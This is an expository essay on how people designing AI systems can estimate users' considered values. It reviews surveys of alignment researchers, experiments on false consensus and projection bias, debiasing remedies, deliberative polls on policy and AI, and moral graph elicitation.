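People who work on AI alignment often have to predict what others would want from an AI system, but they may find even their colleagues hard to predict. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the results of a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then rated how much they thought the alignment community as a whole believed them.

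Alignment researchers accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues considered promising. The favorites were evaluations, which test what AI models can do, and interpretability, which studies how models work inside. Practical methods for training and controlling models came next, followed by plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, and then work that was more theoretical.

Respondents were wrong about several other questions. The table includes views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and on capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful.

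| Question | What respondents tended to think | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be AGI within five years? | No | Yes |
| Are capabilities and alignment research mutually exclusive? | No | Yes |
| Will alignment make significant progress before AGI? | More optimistic than expected | Less hopeful |
| Should the field involve more disciplines? | Over 55% agreed | A lukewarm response |

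Alignment researchers also overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence as the quality that makes someone effective. They underestimated how much colleagues valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills.

Most of these results look more like pluralistic ignorance than the false consensus effect, which Berg and colleagues compare them to, because respondents attributed views to the community that they tended not to share. Respondents would have predicted the community's views on AGI more accurately if they had projected their own views more. Testing for false consensus would require comparing the predictions of people who expected AGI soon with those of people who didn't.

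The pattern may depend on what evidence researchers have of each other's views. They can learn which research directions are popular from papers, job advertisements and grants. They learn about views on AGI or intelligence mainly from what people say, and some people say much more than others. In written comments, respondents described the community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. If those leaders expected AGI soon, others might have assumed that everyone did. The survey did not test this explanation.

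Some of the apparent errors may be due to who answered the survey. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. They asked respondents to predict the views of the whole alignment community, but compared those predictions with the views of the respondents alone. If people who expected AGI within five years were too busy to fill in the survey, the predictions could have been accurate for the community even though they didn't match the sample.

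The survey is also at most indirect evidence about forecasts of considered values. It asked researchers about the present views of people in their own field, who use the same terms and read the same papers. It did not ask them to predict the general public's views, now or after reflection. Their mistakes show that people can belong to a group and talk to its members yet still misjudge what those members think. The mistakes don't prove that researchers would misjudge the public, for whom they might rely on opinion polls instead of impressions.

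### How researchers differ from the people they design for

The same survey suggests which views a group of alignment researchers may lack. Most respondents were under 30, and more than four-fifths were men. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. A team of ten picked at random from the 125 respondents would have about a 72% chance (0.968¹⁰) of including no conservatives. Averaging the forecasts of a team without conservatives would not correct an error that its members shared but conservatives did not.

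The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues scored high on compassion and low on traditionalism, which covers loyalty and respect for authority. Berg and colleagues give no comparable scores for the public on these moral values, but they found the researchers more open to new ideas, more conscientious, more extraverted and more prone to negative emotions than the general population. These differences in personality may make researchers' own conclusions a poorer guide to what users would think after reflection.

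Researchers' values and personalities also predicted their professional opinions better than chance. How much someone valued liberty was the best single predictor of whether they supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development. Women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. If researchers agree on what an AI system should aim at, some of that agreement may come from who joined the field.

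Over 70% of the respondents also had extremely low discount rates on a questionnaire about money, meaning they were willing to wait for a larger payment. In this, they resemble the most patient choice architects in Cologne. Compared with impatient architects, those architects expected others to be more patient and imposed more patience on them. If researchers project their ideals in the same way, they may be too quick to assume that a lonely user would, on reflection, give up a pleasant evening with the assistant for friendships that might take months to build.

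## What reduces the biases

A designer who has read about false consensus and projection will probably try to correct for them, perhaps by reminding herself that users differ from her, picturing a lonely user's evening, or asking a colleague to argue the other side. Psychologists have tested most of these remedies, usually on predictions of other people's present opinions and choices. A remedy that improves those predictions should help the designer estimate what users think now, but it may not help her predict how much their views would change after reflection.

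Reducing a bias is also different from improving accuracy, since someone who projects less can end up further from the truth.

### Warnings and feedback

Krueger and Clement tried to remove the false consensus effect in their experiment with 40 personality statements. They explained the effect to some of the 122 students and asked them to bear it in mind. A second group saw the correct percentage after each estimate. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

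| Group | Gap between estimates by students who agreed and disagreed | Correlation between students' answers and their errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12.7 points | 0.12 | 22.4 points |
| Warning | 12.0 points | 0.15 | 22.5 points |
| Feedback | 10.9 points | 0.16 | 18.3 points |
| Both | 9.1 points | 0.22 | 19.3 points |

The correlation measures what Krueger and Clement call truly false consensus. Neither the warning nor the feedback significantly reduced the correlation or the gap, though with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The warning alone did not improve accuracy. Feedback reduced the average error by three or four points because students learned that their estimates were too extreme and moved them toward the middle, but they still relied on their own answers as much as before.

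Krueger and Clement explain this using the psychologist Hal Arkes's distinction between biases that come from a poor strategy and biases that come from automatic associations. People can replace a poor strategy once someone points it out, but Krueger and Clement think false consensus comes from automatic associations. If so, adding a paragraph about bias to its handbook won't help a design team much.

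### Considering the opposite

Giving people something specific to think about may also reduce bias more than telling them to be fair. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were prompted to consider opposite possibilities, either by direct instruction or by materials that made those possibilities more prominent. In both experiments, this corrected bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

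Asking whether you would trust a study's methods if it had found the opposite mainly reduces naive realism. Suppose the designer reads a study that supports her rule by finding that companion apps make people lonelier. If she would not have trusted the same methods had the study found the reverse, she has less reason to expect the study to convince users who read it.

Neither experiment asked people to predict what others think, and there is little evidence that the remedy helps with such predictions. The phone experiment described earlier had no neutral comparison, so we can't tell whether writing reasons for the opposite choice helped. Krueger and Clement's students still relied mostly on their own answers after predicting the estimate of a stranger who disagreed with them. Considering the opposite may make someone less sure she is right without giving her any idea how many people disagree.

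### Training with practice

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested much more intensive teaching in *Debiasing Decisions*. Their second experiment covered three biases, including social projection, the assumption that other people's emotions, thoughts and values are similar to one's own. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and suggested ways to counter them, such as considering other perspectives. Players also made decisions that could reveal each bias, learned how biased they had been, and got more practice.

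Participants took a test of projection before the training, immediately afterwards and 12 weeks later, with different questions each time. The table gives the reduction in projection as a standardized effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Training | Immediately afterwards | 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 1.11 | 0.54 |
| Video | 0.49 | 0.14 |

Of the 238 people who completed the laboratory session, 192 completed the follow-up. Every participant received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test again. Retesting can't explain the game's advantage over the video, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other.

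Right after training, people who had watched the video recognized examples of the biases better than people who had played the game (74 versus 63 on a 0–100 scale), but the game players showed less projection. Recognizing a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, which is consistent with the failure of Krueger and Clement's warning.

The test measured how biased people's answers were, not how accurate their predictions were. Someone who learned never to use their own opinion might score very well on it, but would have lost almost all of the little accuracy that students had on Krueger and Clement's statements. Morewedge and colleagues also dropped the test's questions about the curse of knowledge because they did not fit statistically with the others, so the experiment provides no evidence about that error.

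Training of this kind may carry over to professional decisions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* describes a study in which one session of game-based training seemed to help people decide whether to withdraw a car with a doubtful engine from a race. However, that exercise measures confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes, and doesn't require anyone to predict what other people value.

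### Imagining users and asking them

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments and found no consistent evidence that imagining another person's perspective helps you understand them. When the researchers described several such tests to 336 people, 68% predicted that participants who imagined the other person's perspective would do better.

In nine of the experiments, people predicted the preferences and opinions of someone they had been paired with, often a romantic partner. Imagining that person's perspective slightly increased the average error (effect size 0.16) and did not reliably change two other measures of accuracy.

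In one of these experiments, when people imagined being their partner, their predictions became less biased toward their own opinions but not much more accurate. The correlation between their own opinions and their predictions fell from 0.57 to 0.37, while the correlation between their predictions and the partner's real opinions hardly changed (0.48 without imagining and 0.46 with it). They got more answers exactly right, 6.0 out of 21 compared with 4.9, but in a repeat of the experiment they got fewer right, 4.0 compared with 4.6. When people set their own view aside, they have to replace it with what they imagine, which comes from what they already believed about the other person.

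In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements. The partners replied in their own words, so the predictors still had to turn the replies into numbers.

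| Preparation | Average error on the scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about every statement cut the average error by 40%. It also made people's predictions more similar to their own opinions, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.35 for those who prepared as they liked. This happened because people who asked learned how much they and their partners agreed, but a researcher who measured only projection might have concluded that asking made them more biased.

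People who had asked were no more confident in their predictions than the others. A later review, *Through a looking glass, darkly*, likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective way to understand someone else's mind, and that people seem largely unable to tell when their method is effective. So a designer who spends an afternoon imagining users' lives and then feels she understands them should give that feeling little weight.

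The couples' accuracy improved only on the statements they had discussed. Eyal and colleagues expected this because the answers to their statements were largely unrelated to one another. Similarly, asking users about privacy will help a designer predict their views on nudging only if their views on the two topics are related.

Asking also works best for opinions that people already have. A user can say whether he likes suggestions to call a friend, but if the designer asks what he would think after a day of briefing and discussion, he has to forecast too. He may know himself better than she does, but he could still project his present state onto his later self.

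### Matching the forecaster's state

Forecasters could avoid some projection by making their predictions in the same state as the people they are predicting. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suggest this because, in the experiment on counting symbols, predictors were right on average about workers in the same state as themselves, whether fresh or tired. They also note that in other research neither higher pay nor greater expertise improved forecasts much.

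Matching removed the shared error but left most of the noise in individual guesses. A typical fresh predictor's guess about fresh workers was still wrong by about 11 grids. Tired predictors' guesses were only 0.7 grids closer for tired workers than for fresh ones. One designer who stays up until two in the morning to think about a lonely user may therefore gain very little. Matching is more useful to a company that averages many forecasts, because averaging removes the remaining noise.

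The company could also recruit forecasters who are already in the relevant state. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch cite research in which organizations learned useful things by asking local people to predict the effects of programs meant for them. Similarly, people who talk to the assistant late at night could predict how others like them would respond to a nudge.

For considered values, the closest match would be a forecaster who had gone through the idealization procedure herself. This might reduce any tendency to project unreflective views onto people who have reflected, but the idea extrapolates from an experiment about tiredness and hasn't been tested. Matching also can't remove the curse of knowledge, because a designer can't unlearn research she has read.

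### Reversing the projection formula

If matching is impossible, a forecaster could try to remove projection from her number afterwards. Let *P* be her prediction, *O* the value she places on something in her own state, and *T* its true value to the other person. The formula given earlier says that *P* = (1 − α)*T* + α*O*. Solving for the true value gives:

*T* = (*P* − α*O*) / (1 − α)

The designer values a suggestion to call a friend at 80 herself, and she predicted that a user would value it at 44. With α = 0.4, the corrected prediction is (44 − 32)/0.6 = 20. With α = 0.2, it is (44 − 16)/0.8 = 35. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on how accurately α is estimated.

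Estimates of α are poor even for simple tasks. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimated a similar quantity from their data on willingness to work. They got 0.23 assuming each extra grid is as unpleasant as the last, and 0.41 assuming the grids become steadily more unpleasant. With these figures, the formula would correct the designer's 44 to 33 or 19, respectively. Nobody knows whether either figure applies to loneliness.

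The formula also magnifies other errors, because it divides by 1 − α. With α = 0.4, a random error of 5 points in the original prediction becomes an error of about 8 in the corrected one. If the designer has already lowered her prediction because she knows about projection, the formula will correct for it a second time.

She could estimate her own α from predictions she has checked, using α = (*P* − *T*)/(*O* − *T*). Suppose she valued a different feature at 70 and predicted that users would value it at 45, and a survey found 30. Her α for that question was 15/40, or about 0.38. She would need far more than one result for a reliable estimate, and her α may differ between a question about notifications and one about companionship.

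The direction of the correction is more reliable than its size. If projection is her only error, the user's true value is further from her own than she predicted. Reporting a range from about 19 to 44 would be more honest than giving 20 as the answer.

### Simple rules, scores and mixed groups

Designers can also improve their forecasts by using simple models, without measuring any particular bias. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that very simple mathematical models are more accurate than highly trained professionals at parole decisions, personnel evaluations and clinical psychological testing. In the forecasting tournaments on social change, teams that used simpler models also tended to do better.

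Guessing 50% for all 40 statements in Krueger and Clement's experiment would have given an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 18 to 22 points for the four groups of students. 50% was a better guess than usual because the researchers had left out statements on which almost everyone gives the same answer. A designer could similarly start with a simple estimate, based on a survey of users' present views and the average change seen when people discussed similar questions, and adjust it only for reasons she can write down.

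A designer could score her forecasts to see whether these adjustments help. Weather forecasters are good at estimating the chance of rain but overconfident about general knowledge. According to research reviewed by Morewedge and colleagues, expertise depends on conditions such as clear feedback and how often the predicted event occurs. The designer can run surveys to get frequent feedback on her forecasts of present opinion. But scoring each forecast of considered values would require a completed process such as a deliberative poll, so she may never collect enough scores to learn from.

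Combining forecasters who disagree should help if their errors point in opposite directions. In Krueger and Clement's published averages, students who agreed with "I would like to be a singer" estimated that 57% of adults agreed, and students who disagreed estimated 40%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 48%, fairly close to the actual figure of about 43%. But the correct figure fell between the two groups' averages on only 6 of the 40 statements. For "I wish I were a child again", which 22% of adults said they often think, the groups estimated 69% and 53%.

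Across all 40 statements, the average estimates of students who agreed with a statement were off by 16.2 points, and those of students who disagreed were off by 15.7. Giving the two groups equal weight would have reduced the error only to 15.5. The groups disagreed about each statement, but all the students were undergraduates at one university and apparently shared many mistaken ideas about adults. A company that wants errors to cancel should therefore look for forecasters with different lives and sources of information, as well as different opinions about the rule.

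### Surprisingly popular answers

When a minority knows something that the majority doesn't, an average or a vote will hide it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know these two percentages but not which case is true, and before consulting their own memory they consider both equally likely.

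1. Someone who thinks the answer is yes gives a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% to Philadelphia being the capital. That person predicts that 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78% of people will say yes.
2. Someone who thinks the answer is no gives it a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and predicts that 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66% will say yes.
3. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% say yes and 40% say no. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73% yes.
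4. Only 60% actually said yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted. The method selects "no", which is correct.

If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, the average prediction would be 77%, and the method would correctly select "yes".

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge.

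The method works because each person's answer is evidence about a fact that is the same for everyone. The question "Do you want the assistant to encourage you to see friends?" has no single correct answer, since one user can truthfully say yes and another no. If 60% say yes when people predicted 73%, the designer learns that more people said no than expected, but not that they are right or that those who said yes would change their minds after reflection.

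She could instead ask, "Would most of a random sample of users support the rule after a day of balanced briefing and discussion?" This question has a correct answer if she specifies the process closely enough that repeated runs would agree. The method might then bring out what only a few people know, such as moderators who have watched similar discussions. But it can only use evidence that the forecasters have, so if they have all misunderstood how users respond to briefing, the surprisingly popular answer could be wrong.

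### Ranking the remedies

None of these experiments measured the accuracy of forecasts about what people would value after reflection, so the remedies below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that they make predictions about other people more accurate. The surprisingly popular method would rank higher for questions of fact, and training would rank higher if the aim were only to reduce bias.

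| Rank | Remedy | What it acts on | Main evidence and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the people concerned | Ignorance of their views, whatever its cause | A randomized experiment found a large gain in accuracy, but only for present opinions they had discussed |
| 2 | Match the forecaster's state | Projection bias | One large experiment on tiredness, in which the shared error disappeared but the noise did not |
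| 3 | Use feedback and simple rules | Extreme estimates | Feedback helped within one session and left false consensus unchanged |
| 4 | Train with practice | False consensus and related projection | The effect lasted 12 weeks, but the test measured bias instead of accuracy |
| 5 | Choose the surprisingly popular answer | A majority that lacks a minority's knowledge | Hundreds of factual questions, but no forecasts of values |
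| 6 | Consider the opposite | Naive realism | Two experiments on judging evidence and personality, not on predicting opinion |
| 7 | Combine forecasters who disagree | Errors in opposite directions | Sound arithmetic, but very little gain on Krueger and Clement's statements |
| 8 | Reverse the projection formula | Projection bias | No test of the correction, and uncertain estimates of α |
| 9 | Give a warning, or imagine the other person | False consensus and projection | Experiments tested both and found no reliable gain in accuracy |

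## Measuring considered values through deliberation and public input

Asking users works better than guessing their views, but users can only report the views they have now. To learn what they would think of the chat-assistant rule after a day of briefing and discussion, the designer has to hold such a day with some of them and then ask them again. Political scientists have done this for many years with deliberative polls, mostly on public policy.

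### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll usually goes like this:

1. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal.
2. A random sample of people fill in a questionnaire before they see any of the materials.
3. They meet, often for a long weekend, and the organizers randomly assign them to small groups with trained moderators.
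4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts with opposing views.
5. The participants fill in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.
6. If possible, a control group fills in both questionnaires without any briefing or discussion.

The organizers then compare how much the two groups changed. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 44% in the control group. News and other outside events could explain 4 points of the participants' rise, which leaves 11 points to attribute to the deliberation.

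Participants have to talk to each other, though they don't have to reach a joint decision as a jury does. In earlier polls that separated the parts of the process, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. A designer who emails users a balanced summary of the research is therefore unlikely to get the same effect as a day of discussion.

### America in One Room

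*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. All but three stayed to the end. Another 844 voters formed the control group.

The participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of them, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows some of the biggest changes on these 26, and one small change for comparison.

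| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin a 12-country Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Rejoin the same trade agreement | Democrats | 66% | 88% |
| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
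| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | Democrats | 89% | 91% |

The control group's opinions hardly changed. Among participants, the two parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though not always because both sides became more moderate. The share of Democrats who opposed admitting fewer refugees grew from 58% to 75%, and the parties ended up closer because Republicans shifted even more in the same direction.

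People who started at 0 or 10 became less extreme on average on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen without discussion, because someone at the end of a scale can move only one way. But the change was still significant on every proposal when Fishkin and colleagues compared it with the control group.

### Framing, selection and group pressure

The organizers of a deliberative poll choose the proposals, the arguments and the experts, and any of these choices could tilt the result. In Dallas, participants became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees. Biased materials could have caused this, but so could better arguments or the stories told by participants who had undocumented relatives and friends. Participants also became more conservative on the economy, which a general liberal slant would not explain. A company running its own poll could test for framing by having supporters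 and opponents of the rule write separate briefings, then randomly assigning one briefing to each small group.

Selection bias is harder to deal with. A weekend of political discussion appeals to some people more than others, so a sample can match the population in age and party while still overrepresenting people who enjoy changing their minds. The control group shows what would have happened to opinion without the event, but not how people who would never attend would have responded to it.

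To limit group pressure, the organizers held no votes or shows of hands and trained moderators to keep their views to themselves. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. These precautions reduce the pressure to give an acceptable answer, but one persuasive person could still win over the rest of the group.

The 523 participants stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend, so there were roughly 40 groups. If events within a group gave its members' answers a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the overall result would be 1 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.6 times as large as for people who had reflected separately. The participants would then provide about as much information as 327 independent people.

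Comparing the groups can also help show how much the outcome of reflection depends on who is in each group. If each group has 13 members and overall support is near 50%, chance alone would give the groups' percentages a standard deviation of about 14 points. A much larger spread would give the designer reason to doubt that another weekend would produce the same result.

A weekend of deliberation also falls far short of the ideal limit of reflection. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants discussed each issue both in small groups and with experts. If each issue had one session of each kind, participants spent three hours on its roughly nine proposals, or about 20 minutes per proposal. That is much longer than the 98 seconds that Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants typically spent on a dilemma, but not long enough to weigh every argument about immigration.

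### Whether anyone predicted the changes

Fishkin and colleagues discuss two theories that give reasons to expect the parties to move further apart. According to one, partisans look for flaws in the other side's arguments and accept their own side's uncritically. The other comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that groups become more extreme when their members hear mostly one side and want to fit in with like-minded people. The organizers expected the parties to move closer together because their event supplied balanced arguments and gave people a reason to seek an accurate answer. They were right about the overall direction, though they say some of the results surprised them too.

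This does not clearly refute the rival theories, because they apply mainly to ordinary conversation. The predictions also didn't specify how far opinion would move on any particular proposal, so we can't use the event to judge how accurate a numerical forecast would have been.

We can still see how some simple forecasts would have done. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2 points for Democrats on the Paris agreement and by 39 points for Republicans on the trade agreement. A forecast that each party would move toward the other would have been wrong about which way Democrats moved on trade and refugees. A liberal who assumed that reflection makes people more liberal would have been right on average about four of the five issues, and a conservative who assumed the opposite would have been right about the economy. The liberal's better score would not show that she understood how people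 reflect, because she might have made the same forecast on any set of issues.

Organizers could collect proper forecasts with little extra work. Before the briefing, they could ask the advisory committee, the moderators and the participants to predict the final percentages. If liberal and conservative forecasters each expected opinion to move their own way, the gap between their predictions would measure naive realism directly. Comparing the predictions with the final questionnaire would show how wrong each group was. Participants could also predict their own final ratings, which would show whether people know how reflection will change their views.

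### What remained ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed up with the same people. It combined their ratings of the 26 most divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, 491 of the participants were still answering.

| Average score | Before | After the weekend | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
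| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the change on immigration remained, and even less of the change on foreign policy. Once the researchers allowed for shifts in the control group's opinions since 2019, the weekend's effects on policy views seemed to have disappeared, even on health care, where more of the change had appeared to last. But a year after the event, participants still differed significantly from the control group in their voting intentions and behavior, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

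Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't undermine the poll as a way of consulting the public, because the poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards people forget, return to their usual friends and news sources, and hear new arguments that may be one-sided.

This defense is reasonable if the participants forgot the arguments, but weaker if their views in Dallas depended on being surrounded by friendly strangers. Organizers could test which explanation is right by giving participants the briefing again a year later, without the group. If participants quickly returned to the views they held at the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

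### Deliberative polls on AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has since held polls on AI, including one at a forum for Meta about AI chatbots (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). People who didn't use chatbots were initially much less willing than users to accept offensive replies. On this and other questions, the gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed as each group moved toward the other. A company that surveys only its current users could therefore misjudge what both those users and the wider public would think after discussion.

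In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll about a Colorado law on algorithms used for predictions and decisions in areas such as employment, health care and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error for a percentage is about 7 points with 202 people and about 14 with 52. A poll of this size can detect changes like those in Dallas, but could easily miss a 5-point change.

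The next month, 503 people from the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. The event involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action.

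Companies that sell agents would welcome that conclusion, so it matters that academics and nonprofit organizations checked the briefing materials. Neither the lab's account nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports how much opinions changed, which a forecaster would need to know to learn from the event.

Participants in both countries also had views on forecasting itself, at least for cultural norms. After thinking about the question, they wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it instead of inferring it from their location or language.

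### Enlightened preferences

Deliberative polls are expensive, so political scientists also use ordinary surveys to estimate "enlightened preferences", which are what a population would prefer if all its members were well informed. They ask people their opinions, test their knowledge and record their backgrounds. They then use a regression to estimate how opinion varies with knowledge among people with similar backgrounds, and predict what each person's opinion would be with a high level of knowledge and the same background.

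Suppose the designer gives users a quiz about research on companion apps. Let *K* be the share of questions a user gets right, from 0 to 1, and let *A* be 1 for a user who lives alone and 0 for anyone else. With invented numbers, the regression might find that the probability of supporting the chat-assistant rule is:

0.50 + 0.30*K* + 0.10*A* − 0.60*KA*

The last term, the interaction, allows the relationship between knowledge and opinion to differ between groups. Among the half of users who live with others, support rises from 50% at no knowledge to 80% at full knowledge. Among the half who live alone, it falls from 60% to 30%, perhaps because studies have found that nudges seldom help them.

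| | Live with others | Live alone | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score now | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Support now | 68% | 54% | 61% |
| Predicted support at full knowledge | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The enlightened estimate is 55%, 6 points below present support. Asking only the best-informed users would give 70% (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30) if four-fifths of them live with others. The regression corrects for this by giving people who live alone the weight they have among all users.

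The main objection is that knowledgeable people may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. Some users who live with others may have read the research because they already distrusted companion apps. Suppose this explains two-thirds of the link between knowledge and support in that group. Teaching everyone the facts would then raise the group's support only from 68% to 72%, and overall support would be 51% instead of 55%. If knowledge had no effect on opinion in either group, overall support would stay at 61% instead of falling to 55%.

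Adding background questions helps only if they capture the relevant differences. Another reason for caution is that briefing alone changed few opinions in some deliberative polls, which suggests that giving people facts may not make them think like those who already knew them. Enlightened preferences also leave out discussion, so they correspond to a different idealization procedure from a deliberative poll.

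The method has the advantage of producing a numerical forecast before any deliberative event. Organizers could calculate enlightened preferences from the first questionnaire and compare them with the results of the last one. If the estimates were regularly close to those results, companies could use them where a full poll was too expensive.

### Moral graphs

Most surveys ask which option people prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose moral graph elicitation, which instead asks what people pay attention to when they choose, and then which of two values is wiser. They object to averaging people's present values because people learn over time, and an average gives no extra weight to those who have learned more.

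In their trial, each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do homework, and the third asked what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how an AI system should respond.

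People often begin such an interview with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". The chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the person has lived by a similar value, or whom they admire for doing so. It then tries to identify what the person attends to in such choices and sets aside anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy is part of what they value.

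The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. One participant's card on the abortion question included chances for the girl to see her life from an older person's point of view. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied, and 97% completed one.

Participants next compared values that other people had expressed. Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a particular context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the old one or balance it against other concerns. Because this is hard to judge in the abstract, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

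The moral graph has an arrow from one value to another when most participants who judged the change agreed that it was a gain in wisdom. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. Suppose participants judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. B and C each have one direct win, but PageRank passes part of A's score to B and part of B's score to C, so B's win over A also raises C's score. With the usual setting, which passes on 85% of each score, A gets 18% of the total, B gets 34% and C gets 47%.

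The trial involved 500 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants where their own value ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, and 89% agreed that the position was fair.

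That agreement is encouraging, but someone can accept a ranking as fair without adopting the value ranked above their own. The arrows are also weaker evidence of considered values than a change in a deliberative poll, because participants judged a fictional person's change of mind instead of reporting their own. The typical participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

The stories are a more serious problem. The researchers designed them to make each change sound like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. GPT-4 could perhaps write an equally convincing story about someone making the opposite change. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half the participants the reverse story. If most people approved of the change in both directions, the arrow would reflect how the stories were written.

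Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at whether the process brings out relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, though it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This fits the idea that experienced people can influence the result without anyone naming them as experts. But the value appeared in only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%), and the researchers tested the idea on only one question.

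### Public input to AI specifications

Value-alignment researchers often don't ask people about their values. Smart and colleagues found so many papers using language models in place of human raters that they added a question about the practice to their review. AI companies have consulted the public a few times, usually with methods that involve less reflection than a deliberative poll.

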